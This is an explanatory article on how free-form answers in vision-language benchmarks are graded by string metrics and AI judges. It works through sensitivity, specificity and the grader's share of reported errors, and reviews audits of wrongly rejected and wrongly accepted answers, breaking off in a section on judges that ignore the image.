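# Grader error in vision-language model benchmarks: measuring how many reported errors come from the judge

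## How free-form answers about images are graded, and how to define the grader's share of errors

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a stored correct answer called the reference answer. The standard task is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about a picture. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the free-form version of the task, with questions and answers in ordinary language, and collected about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images.

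Free-form answers are closer to how people use these models than multiple choice is, but they are harder to grade. Each one has to be checked for whether its wording amounts to the right answer, and a single benchmark run can produce thousands, so the grading is automated. The grader is either a short program that compares strings or, increasingly, a second AI model, called a judge. Graders make two kinds of mistakes. A wrong rejection is a correct answer marked incorrect, and a wrong acceptance is an incorrect answer marked correct. If a benchmark reports that a model failed on 23% of the questions, some of those failures may be wrong rejections.

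*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a jet on a runway, with the question "What airline is this?" The model answers "Air France". The benchmark marks this wrong because the reference answer is "Airfrance", without the space, though hardly anyone looking at the photograph would call it an error.

### Comparing strings

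The simplest grader checks whether two strings are identical. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers per question, partly because people disagree and partly because several answers can be right at once ("white", "tan" and "off-white" for the same object). A model's answer earned one mark if at least three of the ten people had given exactly that answer, and a third of a mark per matching person if fewer had. Before comparing answers, the program put them in lower case, turned number words into digits and dropped punctuation and articles. Agrawal and colleagues decided against measures of word similarity because these tend to group words that a grader must keep apart, such as "left" and "right".

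This method suited a dataset in which 89% of the answers were single words, but it works much less well for a model that writes "The sign says STOP". It also fails on the airline example, because after lowercasing and removing punctuation, one string still has a space and the other doesn't.

A more lenient comparison counts edits. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) for questions about text in images. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalized distance between 0 and 1. An answer scores one minus the normalized distance if that distance is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. The cut-off is there because an answer with half its characters wrong is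 probably the wrong piece of text, not a slightly misread version of the right one.

In lower case, "air france" and "airfrance" differ by one character in ten, so the answer scores 0.9. But a model that reads the bus number 415 as 416 has one character in three wrong and still scores 0.67, though it would put the passenger on the wrong bus. Counting edits cannot separate a harmless character from a decisive one. (ANLS also gives partial marks, so anyone who wants a plain correct or incorrect from it has to pick a threshold.)

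According to *ChartAgent* (2025), benchmarks on reading charts conventionally accept any number within 5% of the reference. This tolerance is reasonable when the model has to estimate the height of an unlabelled bar, but not when the answer is a year. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 passes as a match for 2008. Any year from 1908 to 2108 would also pass. *EvoChart* therefore labels each question as strict or flexible and allows the 5% only where the reader has to estimate a value. *ChartQAPro* (2025) uses a single metric that applies exact match to years and multiple-choice questions, a small tolerance to other numbers, and ANLS to text.

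All these programs work from the two strings and perhaps a label for the question type. They have no access to the picture or to the meaning of the words.

### Judges that read only text

A text-only judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer, the tested model's answer and written instructions, but not the image, and returns a verdict. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade answers to 161 questions about laboratory images such as gels and plasmid maps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade models on what people infer from a scene at a glance. It splits each reference answer into separate criteria, 723 across 522 tasks, and counts an answer as correct only if the judge finds that it meets every criterion.

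An all-or-nothing rule like that changes the error rates. If a judge wrongly marks a met criterion as unmet 4% of the time, and these errors are independent, it rejects about 12% of correct answers graded on three criteria. Wrong acceptances become rarer, at least for answers that miss more than one criterion, because the judge has to wrongly pass every missed criterion to accept the answer.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes a two-stage grader that needs fewer judge calls. A program extracts the final answer, normalizes it and compares it with the reference. A text-only judge checks the answer only if the strings differ, and the answer counts as correct if either stage accepts it. The judge can accept a correct answer that the program rejected, such as "Air France", but it cannot reverse the program's wrong acceptances, and it adds some of its own. The score therefore depends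 on the error rates of the whole pipeline.

Whether an answer is marked correct depends largely on the grader's instructions. The judge prompt in *VISTAQA* (2026), which is fairly typical, instructs the judge to accept paraphrases and differences between singular and plural, reject vague or incomplete answers, and require the exact number in counting questions. For text in images, the judge should ignore capitalization and minor punctuation but not incorrect characters or different words. It is not clear how a judge that applies this rule literally should treat a missing space. *ReVision* (2026) reproduces official grading rules that depend on how specific an answer is. Under these rules, "terraces" is incorrect when the reference is the Longji terraces, while "a severe storm, tornado, or hurricane" is correct for "high winds". Another benchmark could reasonably have decided both cases the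 other way. Because correctness depends on the standard chosen, anyone measuring a grader's errors needs to fix the standard first.

A text-only judge gets its information about the image from the reference answer, so if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it exactly will reject correct answers. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in mathematics, where an expert check of 100 answers on which two judges disagreed found 11 wrong or incomplete references. Other cases cannot be settled from the text alone. If the reference names a sample on a gel and the model gives a lane number, the two may well refer to the same thing, but confirming that requires looking at the gel.

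The advantage of a judge that only compares two short texts is that it cannot misread the image. *VisionThink* (2025) grades only in text, on the grounds that language models judged more accurately than VLMs, hallucinated less and cost less to run. Its check of 1,000 cases found no misclassifications, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. Lau and colleagues compared their judge, the small and cheap model GPT-5-mini, with human experts on 4,685 responses and found 99.9% agreement, or roughly five disagreements. Their reference answers were short and had been vetted by several experts, which makes a judge's task about as easy as it gets, so the same figure shouldn't be expected where references are long or careless.

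### Judges that look at the image

An image-reading judge is a VLM that receives the picture too. It may or may not have a reference answer.

When the grader has a reference answer, the image serves as extra evidence. In *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the image and the task and checks the model's answer against the reference. It also rates how well the model's explanation fits the image, which a text-only judge could not do.

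Without a reference answer, a judge more or less has to solve the question itself before it can grade a response. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 VLMs as judges on 180 items, each with an image, a question and a proposed answer. Of these answers, 84 were correct and 96 were incorrect. On average, the judges rejected only 42.4% of the incorrect answers and also rejected 23.3% of the correct ones. When asked the questions directly, the same models got 52.1% right on average, which probably explains much of their grading error.

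These items are hard to judge because the wrong answers are plausible, being real mistakes by a capable model, GPT-5.4 mini. That model was also one of the judges, and it rejected only 17.7% of its own incorrect answers, the lowest rate of any judge. The results therefore do not transfer to other benchmarks and are not directly comparable with the 99.9% from *VIALS*. Still, the gap is so wide that automated grading very likely depends mostly on the reference answer.

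Pairwise judges receive two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The prompt in *Lost in Translation* (2026) asks a VLM to weigh correctness together with completeness, level of detail, relevance and clarity. Both answers may be wrong, so a pairwise verdict does not establish whether either is correct and cannot produce the kind of score discussed here. Pairwise tests do reveal tendencies that may also affect a judge's correct/incorrect grading. In one case from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), the judge picked the more detailed of two descriptions of a cat on a laptop, although that description called the black laptop silver. When the judge first wrote its own description and used it as a reference, it got the colour right and switched to the other answer, so it had been able to see the colour from the start. This is a single example, but it suggests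 that having a reference helps partly by directing the judge's attention, even when the reference contains only what the judge could have worked out itself.

### Four outcomes and the reported score

For correct/incorrect grading, every answer falls into one of four cells, because it is either correct or incorrect and the grader either accepts or rejects it. Take 1,000 answers from one model, of which 800 are truly correct, and a judge that accepts 92% of correct answers and rejects 85% of incorrect ones. The expected counts are these:

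| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer truly correct | 736 | 64 (wrong rejections) | 800 |
| Answer truly incorrect | 30 (wrong acceptances) | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 766 | 234 | 1,000 |

An answer is "truly correct" if careful human labellers would mark it correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same set-up in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and assume that people either agree on each answer or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. That is an idealisation, but measuring a judge's errors requires some standard of this kind. Under this definition, when a judge rejects a correct answer because the reference is faulty, the case counts as a wrong rejection, even though the judge followed its instructions.

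The table has no cell for answers without a verdict. Judges sometimes return output that the scoring program cannot parse, and *ReVision* treats this as an evaluation error rather than a wrong answer. Counting such cases as "incorrect" lowers the judge's measured sensitivity for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

Four rates describe the table:

- True accuracy, θ, is the share of all answers that are truly correct. Here it is 800/1,000, or 80%.
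- Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts: 736/800, or 92%.
- Specificity, q0, is the share of truly incorrect answers that the grader rejects: 170/200, or 85%.
- The reported score, p, is the share of all answers that the grader accepts: 766/1,000, or 76.6%.

A benchmark normally publishes only p. The other three need human labels.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be reported together, since a judge can raise either one by being lenient or strict with every answer. Among the 14 judges that Cai and colleagues tested, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B had the highest specificity, rejecting 66.7% of the incorrect answers, but it also rejected 60.7% of the correct ones. Its sensitivity and specificity (q0 + q1) summed to 1.06, close to the 1 expected from a judge that flips a coin, whatever the coin's bias.

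The reported score follows from the other three rates. Accepted answers come from two places. A fraction θ of all answers is correct and the grader accepts a share q1 of those, which contributes θq1. The remaining fraction 1 − θ is incorrect and the grader wrongly accepts a share 1 − q0 of those, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Adding the two gives

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

With the numbers above, that is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.736 + 0.030 = 0.766. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the same relation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and note that it is classical in the statistics of measurement error, where the "judge" is typically a medical test and θ is the share of people who have the disease.

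Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0), which is a straight line in θ. With this judge, a model that gets everything wrong scores 15%, and one that gets everything right scores 92%. Each point of real improvement raises the score by 0.77 points. Given good estimates of q0 and q1, solving for θ gives an estimate of it from p.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who ask how much of a benchmark result is grader error may have any of three things in mind.

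One is the grader's share of reported errors: of all the answers that the grader rejected, how many were in fact correct? Wrong rejections make up a fraction θ(1 − q1) of all answers and rejections make up 1 − p, so

grader's share of reported errors = θ(1 − q1) / (1 − p).

In the example, this share is 64/234, or 27%. It is the relevant number for someone who reads through a model's failures to decide what to fix, because more than a quarter of the answers they read would be correct and need no fix. It is easy to confuse with 1 − q1, the judge's 8% rate of rejecting correct answers, because both fractions have the same numerator. The 8% is 64 out of the 800 correct answers, while the 27% is 64 out of the 234 rejected ones.

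The corresponding measure for accepted answers is the share that are wrong, (1 − θ)(1 − q0)/p, which here is 30/766, or 4%. It matters to someone who reuses accepted answers, for instance as training data, or who wants to know how far to trust any one of them.

Then there is the net bias, p − θ, the distance between the reported score and the true accuracy. In the example it is 76.6% − 80%, or −3.4 percentage points. Substituting the formula for p gives

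p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1),

which is wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections, each as a fraction of all answers: 3.0% − 6.4%. The bias is thus a difference between two kinds of mistake. It can be small when both are large.

None of the three can be worked out from a judge's overall agreement with human labels, the figure papers usually report. In the example, agreement is (736 + 170)/1,000, or 90.6%, but that figure alone does not show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. When Cai and colleagues attached a plausible explanation to each proposed answer, their judges' rejection rate for incorrect answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points on average, depending on the type of explanation. But overall agreement fell by less than 2 points, because the judges also became less likely to reject correct answers. For one judge, Gemma 3-27B, agreement rose even though it caught fewer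 mistakes.

### Why the grader's share grows as models improve

Keep the judge exactly as it is and let it grade models of different quality. The counts are per 1,000 answers, rounded.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Grader's share of reported errors | Wrong share of accepted answers | Net bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.5% | 40 | 75 | 9% | 14% | +3.5 |
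| 65.2% | 65.2% | 52 | 52 | 15% | 8% | 0 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 64 | 30 | 27% | 4% | −3.4 |
| 95% | 88.2% | 76 | 8 | 64% | 1% | −6.9 |

The grader's share of reported errors rises from 9% in the first row to 64% in the last, even though the judge gets no worse, mostly because the model makes fewer mistakes. At 50% accuracy, the judge catches 425 of the 500 incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 40 correct ones. At 95% accuracy, there are only 50 incorrect answers, and the judge catches about 42. Wrong rejections rise to 76 because there are more correct answers to reject, so they outnumber the incorrect answers caught.

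A ratio makes the dependence explicit. For every real mistake that the judge catches, the number of wrong rejections is

[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − q1) / q0].

The second factor depends on the judge and is 0.094 here. The first grows without limit as the model's true accuracy approaches 100%. It is 1 at 50% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. For this judge, the ratio reaches one at a true accuracy of about 91%, and above that most reported errors are correct answers that the judge rejected. A model that answered everything correctly would still score only 92%. A better judge raises the accuracy at which wrong rejections become the majority of reported errors, but does not prevent it from happening. With a sensitivity of 99% and the same specificity, it would happen above a true accuracy of roughly 98.8%.

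Something similar seems to happen on real benchmarks. Ye and colleagues attribute 78% of GPT-5.4's reported errors on the document benchmark DocVQA to the grader, at an official score of 95.5%, but their sample contained only about nine errors. Ballon and colleagues reach the same general conclusion for text-only mathematics, that results near the top of the scale depend increasingly on the evaluation pipeline and less on differences in ability.

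The calculation above is too simple because it holds q1 and q0 fixed while the model changes. Ballon and colleagues graded the same answers with two judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, an older judge made for the benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro, Omni-Judge's score was 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of the difficulty scale and 12.0 points lower on the hardest. For GPT-5, the gap stayed within about 2 points throughout. Experts examined a sample of the disagreements on GPT-5's answers and, leaving aside faulty questions and references, found Omni-Judge at fault in 96.4% of them. So a judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it grades and how hard the questions are. Moving to a harder benchmark lowers θ, which by itself shrinks the grader's share, but it may also bring in answers that the judge is worse at recognising, so the net effect has to be measured.

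The second row of the table, where the bias is zero, deserves some suspicion. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel when (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = θ(1 − q1), and solving for θ gives

θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1).

For the example judge, the crossing point is a true accuracy of 0.15/0.23, or 65.2%. The reported score is too high below that point and too low above it, as Lee and colleagues show in general. In their example, q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, so the crossing point is 75%. At the crossing point, the score is right on average, but the example judge still misgrades 104 of the 1,000 answers, 52 in each direction.

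With a weaker judge, the cancellation can hide many more wrong verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the better judges in the test by Cai and colleagues, rejected 61.5% of the incorrect answers and 9.5% of the correct ones when given the image but no reference or explanation. Each rate is based on fewer than 100 answers. If these rates held for a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the reported score would be 80.1%, almost the same as the true accuracy. Yet about 153 of every 1,000 verdicts would be wrong, and 38% of the reported errors would be correct answers.

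## Correct answers that graders mark wrong

The judge in the running example rejects 64 of 800 correct answers. Most rejections of this kind happen because the answer differs from the reference in wording, length or layout. String matching is the best-documented source of these errors, but AI judges make them too.

### Causes of wrong rejection

Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, asked five people to judge each of about 22,000 answers from VQA models of the time. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of the five judged the answer correct even though exact matching gave it less than half credit. The researchers sorted 400 of these cases by cause, and some cases had more than one. The most common cause, at 34%, was that the question had several good answers. For example, "balance" and "pushing" both answer a question about what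 the sticks in a photograph are for. Differences in detail or length accounted for 28%, synonyms for 21%, and vague questions or generic replies for 18%. In 8% of the cases, the human judges had wrongly accepted the answer.

The simplest mismatch is a different word or spelling. One question asked which country's flag was shown, and exact matching marked "american" wrong because the references were "usa" and "united states of america". The missing space in "Airfrance" causes the same kind of mismatch.

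Models that reply in sentences lose marks for the words around the answer. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the reference answer for the location of a women's gym is "C-5", and the model replies "The women's gym is located in C-5." Small changes to the prompt can make this much more common. In their tests, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.8% on TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, when the prompt told it to reply with only the short exact answer. It scored 25.8% when the prompt asked it to "provide a brief, exact answer". Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to wordier replies.

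Graders can mark correct numbers wrong because of their units or punctuation. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), an AI judge rejected "1010" as the reading of a 24-hour clock because the colon was missing, while people accepted it as 10:10. Graders can also reject correct lists because of their order. Exact matching rejects "white and blue" when the reference is "blue and white". ANLS, which scores answers by the number of edits needed to match the reference, also gives this answer zero because at least half of the characters have to change.

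Some answers are more or less specific than the reference, such as "vegetables" against "carrots", or "pink" against "pink and orange and red". One study counts some rejections of these answers as grader error, while another counts them as strict grading. A model may also add detail, answering "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." when the reference for a meeting date is "May 3, 2006". A string comparison then fails, and an AI judge may also reject the answer because the weekday or the time isn't in the reference.

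Finally, the scoring program may fail to find the answer. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes this problem in a benchmark of measurements on medical images. Its standard program reads an answer only if it is between two prescribed tags, and counts any other response as a miss. The program could not read 23.0% of 43,938 responses about tumours and lesions, 26.2% of 37,080 about angles and distances, and 6.6% of 415,278 in a detection task.

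MedVision then has a language model look for the answer anywhere in the response, without seeing the image or the reference. The model must quote the sentence that contains the answer, and a program checks the quotation against the response and extracts the digits. The shares of unreadable responses fell to 10.3%, 9.9% and 1.6%. For Llama-3.2-11B on tumours and lesions, the readable share rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. A recovered measurement can still be wrong, so the increase in readable responses is an upper limit on the correct answers lost to formatting in the recovered responses.

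Such mismatches do not appear in every study. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people each labelled 127 VLM failures and attributed none to a format mismatch. By majority vote, 107 were real errors and 20 came from bad or ambiguous annotation. The sample deliberately included extra cases of suspected bad annotation, so the share of annotation problems is probably lower among failures in general.

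### An audit of 37,000 rejected answers

Ye and colleagues made the largest measurement for VLMs, running six models on six benchmarks with 41,724 questions in total. ST-VQA and TextVQA ask about text in photographs, DocVQA about documents, and InfographicVQA about infographics. They count the human-written and machine-generated parts of ChartQA, which asks about charts, as two benchmarks. Four open-weight models answered the full sets. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered samples of 500 questions on ST-VQA and TextVQA and 200 on each of the others.

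String-based metrics rejected 37,033 of the answers. Ye and colleagues then gave each rejected answer to a text-only judge, DeepSeek-Chat, which decided whether it meant the same as the reference. Because the study uses the AI judge to audit string matching, its results describe the errors of string matching, not of AI judges.

To check the judge, people reviewed 570 of the rejected answers. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances (its precision), and the judge accepted 95.5% of the answers that people accepted (its recall).

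Overall, the judge accepted 31.5% of the answers that string matching had rejected. The shares vary widely by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accepted share of errors, open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Mean score correction, open-weight models (points) | Mean score correction, other two models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 28.5–47.7% | 20.7% | 39.8% | +9.2 | +8.7 |
| TextVQA | 21.2–32.2% | 25.6% | 31.0% | +4.9 | +5.0 |
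| DocVQA | 18.9–46.1% | 30.4% | 77.8% | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| InfographicVQA | 7.2–9.2% | 9.5% | 50.0% | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| ChartQA, human-written | 6.6–14.1% | 15.8% | 30.8% | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 0.0–4.1% | 30.4% | 28.6% | +0.2 | +2.2 |

The overall 31.5% mostly reflects ST-VQA, which supplied about 70% of the rejected answers. If each benchmark counted equally, the share for the open-weight models would be about 19%.

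How much a model's score rises depends on how many of its answers were marked wrong, as well as the share of those that the judge accepts. The judge accepted 46.1% of the Qwen2.5-VL answers marked wrong on DocVQA, but there were so few that the model's score rose by only 2.9 points, from 93.8% to 96.7%. InternVL3 had a larger share of its answers marked wrong on ST-VQA, so accepting a similar proportion of them, 47.7%, raised its score by 7.5 points, from 84.3% to 91.8%.

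Ye and colleagues also sorted questions by answer type. For the open-weight models, the judge accepted 39.2% of the errors on lists and other multi-part answers, and 36.4% on text read from the image. The share was 21.4% for codes and identifiers and 21.1% for numbers, dates and yes/no answers. This ordering is plausible, since a list can be written in more ways than a number.

However, the kind of answer explains only a little of the variation in which errors the judge accepted. Numbers, dates and yes/no answers make up 86% of the machine-generated part of ChartQA, where the judge accepted at most 4.1% of any open-weight model's errors, compared with 21.1% for the same kind of answer across all benchmarks. In the study's own comparison, the benchmark explained 5.0% of the variation, a split between numbers and text explained 3.3%, and the finer grouping explained 2.4%. The four named kinds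 also leave out 42% of the questions, which have a mix of open answers.

Rules can recover some of the lost marks without an AI judge. Ye and colleagues wrote rules that strip surrounding words from the model's answer and others that add equivalent forms of the reference. Stripping words raised the open-weight models' scores by only 0.26 points overall and caused 31 previously accepted answers to be rejected. Adding forms of the reference gained 1.06 points, or 1,767 answers, and caused no new rejections. Using both gained 1.34 points and caused four new rejections. Processing all 166,731 answers took about 45 seconds on an 80-core computer.

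The combined rules recovered 17.4% of the answers the judge had accepted. Recovering most of the others would require recognizing paraphrases or alternative names, which simple rules do not cover. The published totals also imply that the rules accepted roughly 240 answers the judge had rejected. Either the judge was too strict with these or the rules accepted some wrong answers.

### How far the audit can be trusted

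Because Ye and colleagues re-graded only rejected answers, their correction can raise a score but never lower it. Any wrong answers that the string metrics accepted still count as correct. This may matter little for exact matching. Mañas and colleagues found 379 answers (1.7%) that exact matching gave more than half a mark but at most one of five people called correct. They found 3,601 cases in the other direction, and suspected that some of the 379 were noise in the human labels. ANLS and the 5% tolerance for numbers are more lenient and probably accept more wrong answers. GPT-5.4's corrected score of 99.0% on DocVQA is therefore not an estimate of its true accuracy.

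The 77.8% for the same model and benchmark appears to represent only 7 of 9 errors, since the corrected score leaves 2 of the 200 answers wrong. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small counts, runs from roughly 45% to 94%. GPT-5.4's 50.0% on InfographicVQA is similarly uncertain because it appears to represent 5 of 10 errors.

The judge's own mistakes are easier to allow for. Multiplying the accepted share by the precision removes the answers that the judge should not have accepted, and dividing by the recall adds the ones it missed:

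31.5% × 0.976 / 0.955 ≈ 32%.

The two adjustments nearly cancel. But the calculation assumes that the precision and recall from the 570 reviewed answers hold for all 37,033, and the reviewed answers seem to have been a different mix. The published precision, recall, chance-corrected agreement and confidence interval all fit the following counts:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
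| Judge accepts | 322 | 8 | 330 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 225 | 240 |

On this reconstruction, the judge had accepted 58% of the reviewed answers, compared with 31.5% of the full set. The effect of this difference depends on how Ye and colleagues chose the 570 answers. If they deliberately included more answers that the judge had accepted, the review shows how often each verdict is right. People accepted 97.6% of the answers the judge accepted and 6.3% (15/240) of those it rejected. At those rates, people would accept about 35% of the full set (0.315 × 0.976 + 0.685 × 0.063). If the mix differs for some other reason and the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same, the estimate is about 30%.

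Either way, the overall result holds, but the small shares in the table are less reliable. In the reconstruction, the judge accepts 8 of the 233 answers that people reject, or 3.4%. An error rate that high could alone produce nearly all of the 0 to 4% shares on machine-generated ChartQA.

Ye and colleagues repeated the audit with a second text-only judge, moonshot-v1-8k. It accepted 33.7% of the errors, and its acceptance rates across the six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.999 with DeepSeek's. The two judges disagreed on 10.5% of individual answers. These totals imply that both judges accepted about 27% of the errors and that at least one accepted 38%. The pattern across benchmarks thus does not depend on the choice of judge, although two judges can make the same mistakes.

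It is also unclear how strictly Ye and colleagues matched strings. They name ANLS as the metric only for DocVQA and InfographicVQA, although it is also ST-VQA's own metric. If they graded ST-VQA by exact match, some of the answers they rejected, such as "Air France", would have earned most of the credit under ANLS.

Their stored results also had gaps, with 17,643 of 159,696 rows missing some of the benchmark's reference answers. They restored these for a separate score, but the score they call official seems to predate the repair, so some of the rejections may come from incomplete files. Both problems would make string matching look worse than it is, and the first affects the benchmark that dominates the total.

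### Correct answers that AI judges reject

The case for replacing string matching with a judge goes back at least to LAVE, proposed by Mañas and colleagues. A text-only language model receives the question, the reference answers, the answer being graded and eight worked examples, then writes a short reason followed by a rating from 1 to 3. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human verdicts, compared with 0.60 for exact matching.

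The gain was larger where each question had only one reference answer. For the model BLIP-2 on one such benchmark, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.60. For some older models that gave more incorrect answers, exact matching did about as well as the judge. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), for example, uses a small text-only judge where exact matching is insufficient, such as for answers in full sentences.

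A judge of this kind can still reject correct answers, though much of the detailed evidence on how this happens comes from text-only tasks. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) checked 100 verdicts from each of three judges on school mathematics problems with numeric answers. The wrong-rejection rate was 10% for GPT-4o and zero for Gemma-2-27b and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the judges' mistakes involved units. If the rates are counts out of 100, the data are compatible with true rates of about 6% to 17% for GPT-4o and up to about 4% for the other two. The judges evidently applied different rules about units, so stating the rule in the instructions would probably help.

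*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) covers another text-only task, answering questions about long chat histories. POLLUX, a judge model built for Russian, graded the Russian version, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the English one, with 1,543 questions in each. A linguist classified the verdicts that differed from the human labels and found that POLLUX had wrongly rejected 37 answers and DeepSeek-R1 11.

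POLLUX wrongly rejected 37 answers and called 32 of them incomplete. Sixteen of the 37 contained more information than the reference, which the grading rules allowed, yet POLLUX called 13 of these incomplete. In 21 of its 77 misjudgments, which include answers it graded too leniently, its written reasoning was mostly plausible but did not match its verdict. The 37 wrong rejections are 2.4% of all questions, but the rate among correct answers must be higher, because the model did not answer every question correctly. The two judges also worked in different languages, so the choice of judge alone does not explain the difference between their results.

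Graders repeatedly reject correct answers for being incomplete. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's grades with human labels for 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a text-only benchmark about common misconceptions. GPT-5-mini rejected 8.5% of the answers that people had labelled correct, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased, and accepted only four incorrect ones. The same model agreed almost perfectly with experts in *VIALS*, so its wrong-rejection rate does not carry over from one benchmark to another.

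*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o's answers to text-only questions about legislation. People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers. These made up 15% of the correct answers and 28% of the reported errors, close to the 27% in the running example. The judge tended to reject accurate but incomplete answers. Judge instructions such as those in *VISTAQA* require this but don't define how much an answer may leave out.

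Some judges make more lenient mistakes than strict ones. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of mistakes were wrong answers marked correct. The correct answers they marked wrong included mathematical solutions in unusual notation.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared language models and string matching as graders of trivia answers. The judges that agreed best with people tended to wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted. The paper also had the judges grade exact copies of the reference answers, and some judges did not accept all of them. The models tested were from 2024 and earlier, but the test is easy to repeat with a current judge because every rejection is a mistake, so nobody has to label anything.

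Papers seldom publish a judge's wrong-rejection rate separately for questions about images. *Clarify or Answer* reports 82% agreement between people and a GPT-4o judge and attributes the disagreements mainly to the judge's strictness. Besides the clock reading, the judge rejected "the stock is performing well" as a reading of green figures on a screen, on the grounds that more information about the market was needed. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, had people label 150 answers and found its best judge 97.3% accurate. The judge therefore disagreed with people on about four answers, too few for a useful wrong-rejection rate even if all four were rejections of correct answers.

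## Wrong answers that graders mark right

Failure analysis usually starts with the answers that the grader rejected. It can easily miss wrong answers that the grader accepted, because people have little reason to read answers marked correct. Even the large audit by Ye and colleagues covered only rejected answers.

Finding the grader's mistakes by reading accepted answers is also slow, because few of them are wrong. In the running example, about one in four rejected answers was wrongly rejected, but only about one in 26 accepted answers was wrongly accepted. Someone who reads 20 randomly chosen accepted answers has a 45% chance of finding no mistakes.

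The 30 wrong acceptances are 15% of the model's real mistakes and may not be a random sample of them. If the judge has the same weakness as the model it grades, a whole type of mistake can be missing from the list of failures. Tests by Cai and colleagues, whose judges saw the image but had no reference answer, provide some evidence of this. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 17.7% of its own incorrect answers and 28.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 31.2% of its own and 40.6% of GPT-5.4 mini's. Gemini's set had only about 50 incorrect answers, but judges on average found the two sets equally hard.

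### Misreading the image or following the text

An image-reading judge can accept a wrong answer because it misreads the picture the same way the model did. It can also read the picture correctly and still accept the answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*.

In one study, researchers took correct responses and had a model change a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. The judge then compared the two versions, and rating the altered one at least as highly as the original counted as an error. The researchers also asked the judge about the image directly. They attributed the error to misreading the image if the judge answered wrongly, and to following the response's text if it answered correctly.

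| Judge | Accuracy | Errors from misreading the image | Errors from following the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

For all three judges, slightly more than half of the errors came from following the text. A judge with better vision would therefore still make many of them. The split is rough because a judge that correctly guesses the answer to the direct question counts as having read the image.

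The third judge is Flex-Judge after further training by Park and colleagues. They gave it three versions of a response (one correct, one with visual errors, and one with errors in both visual detail and reasoning) and rewarded it for ranking them in that order. Training on about 3,000 examples cut its error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%.

In a second comparison, the untrained judges picked the correct response more than 80% of the time when the altered one also contained bad reasoning. When only the visual detail was wrong, their accuracy fell by over 10%. They seem to have relied mainly on bad reasoning to detect errors, and a fluent wrong answer doesn't provide that clue. However, these judges are small, and they were comparing two responses, which is easier than grading one.

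### Preferring the more detailed answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested whether judges need the image. In every test, the judge picks the better of two answers, and its pick counts as accurate if it matches people's preference. On one benchmark, GPT-4o was 66.5% accurate with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, adding the image changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +4.0 points.

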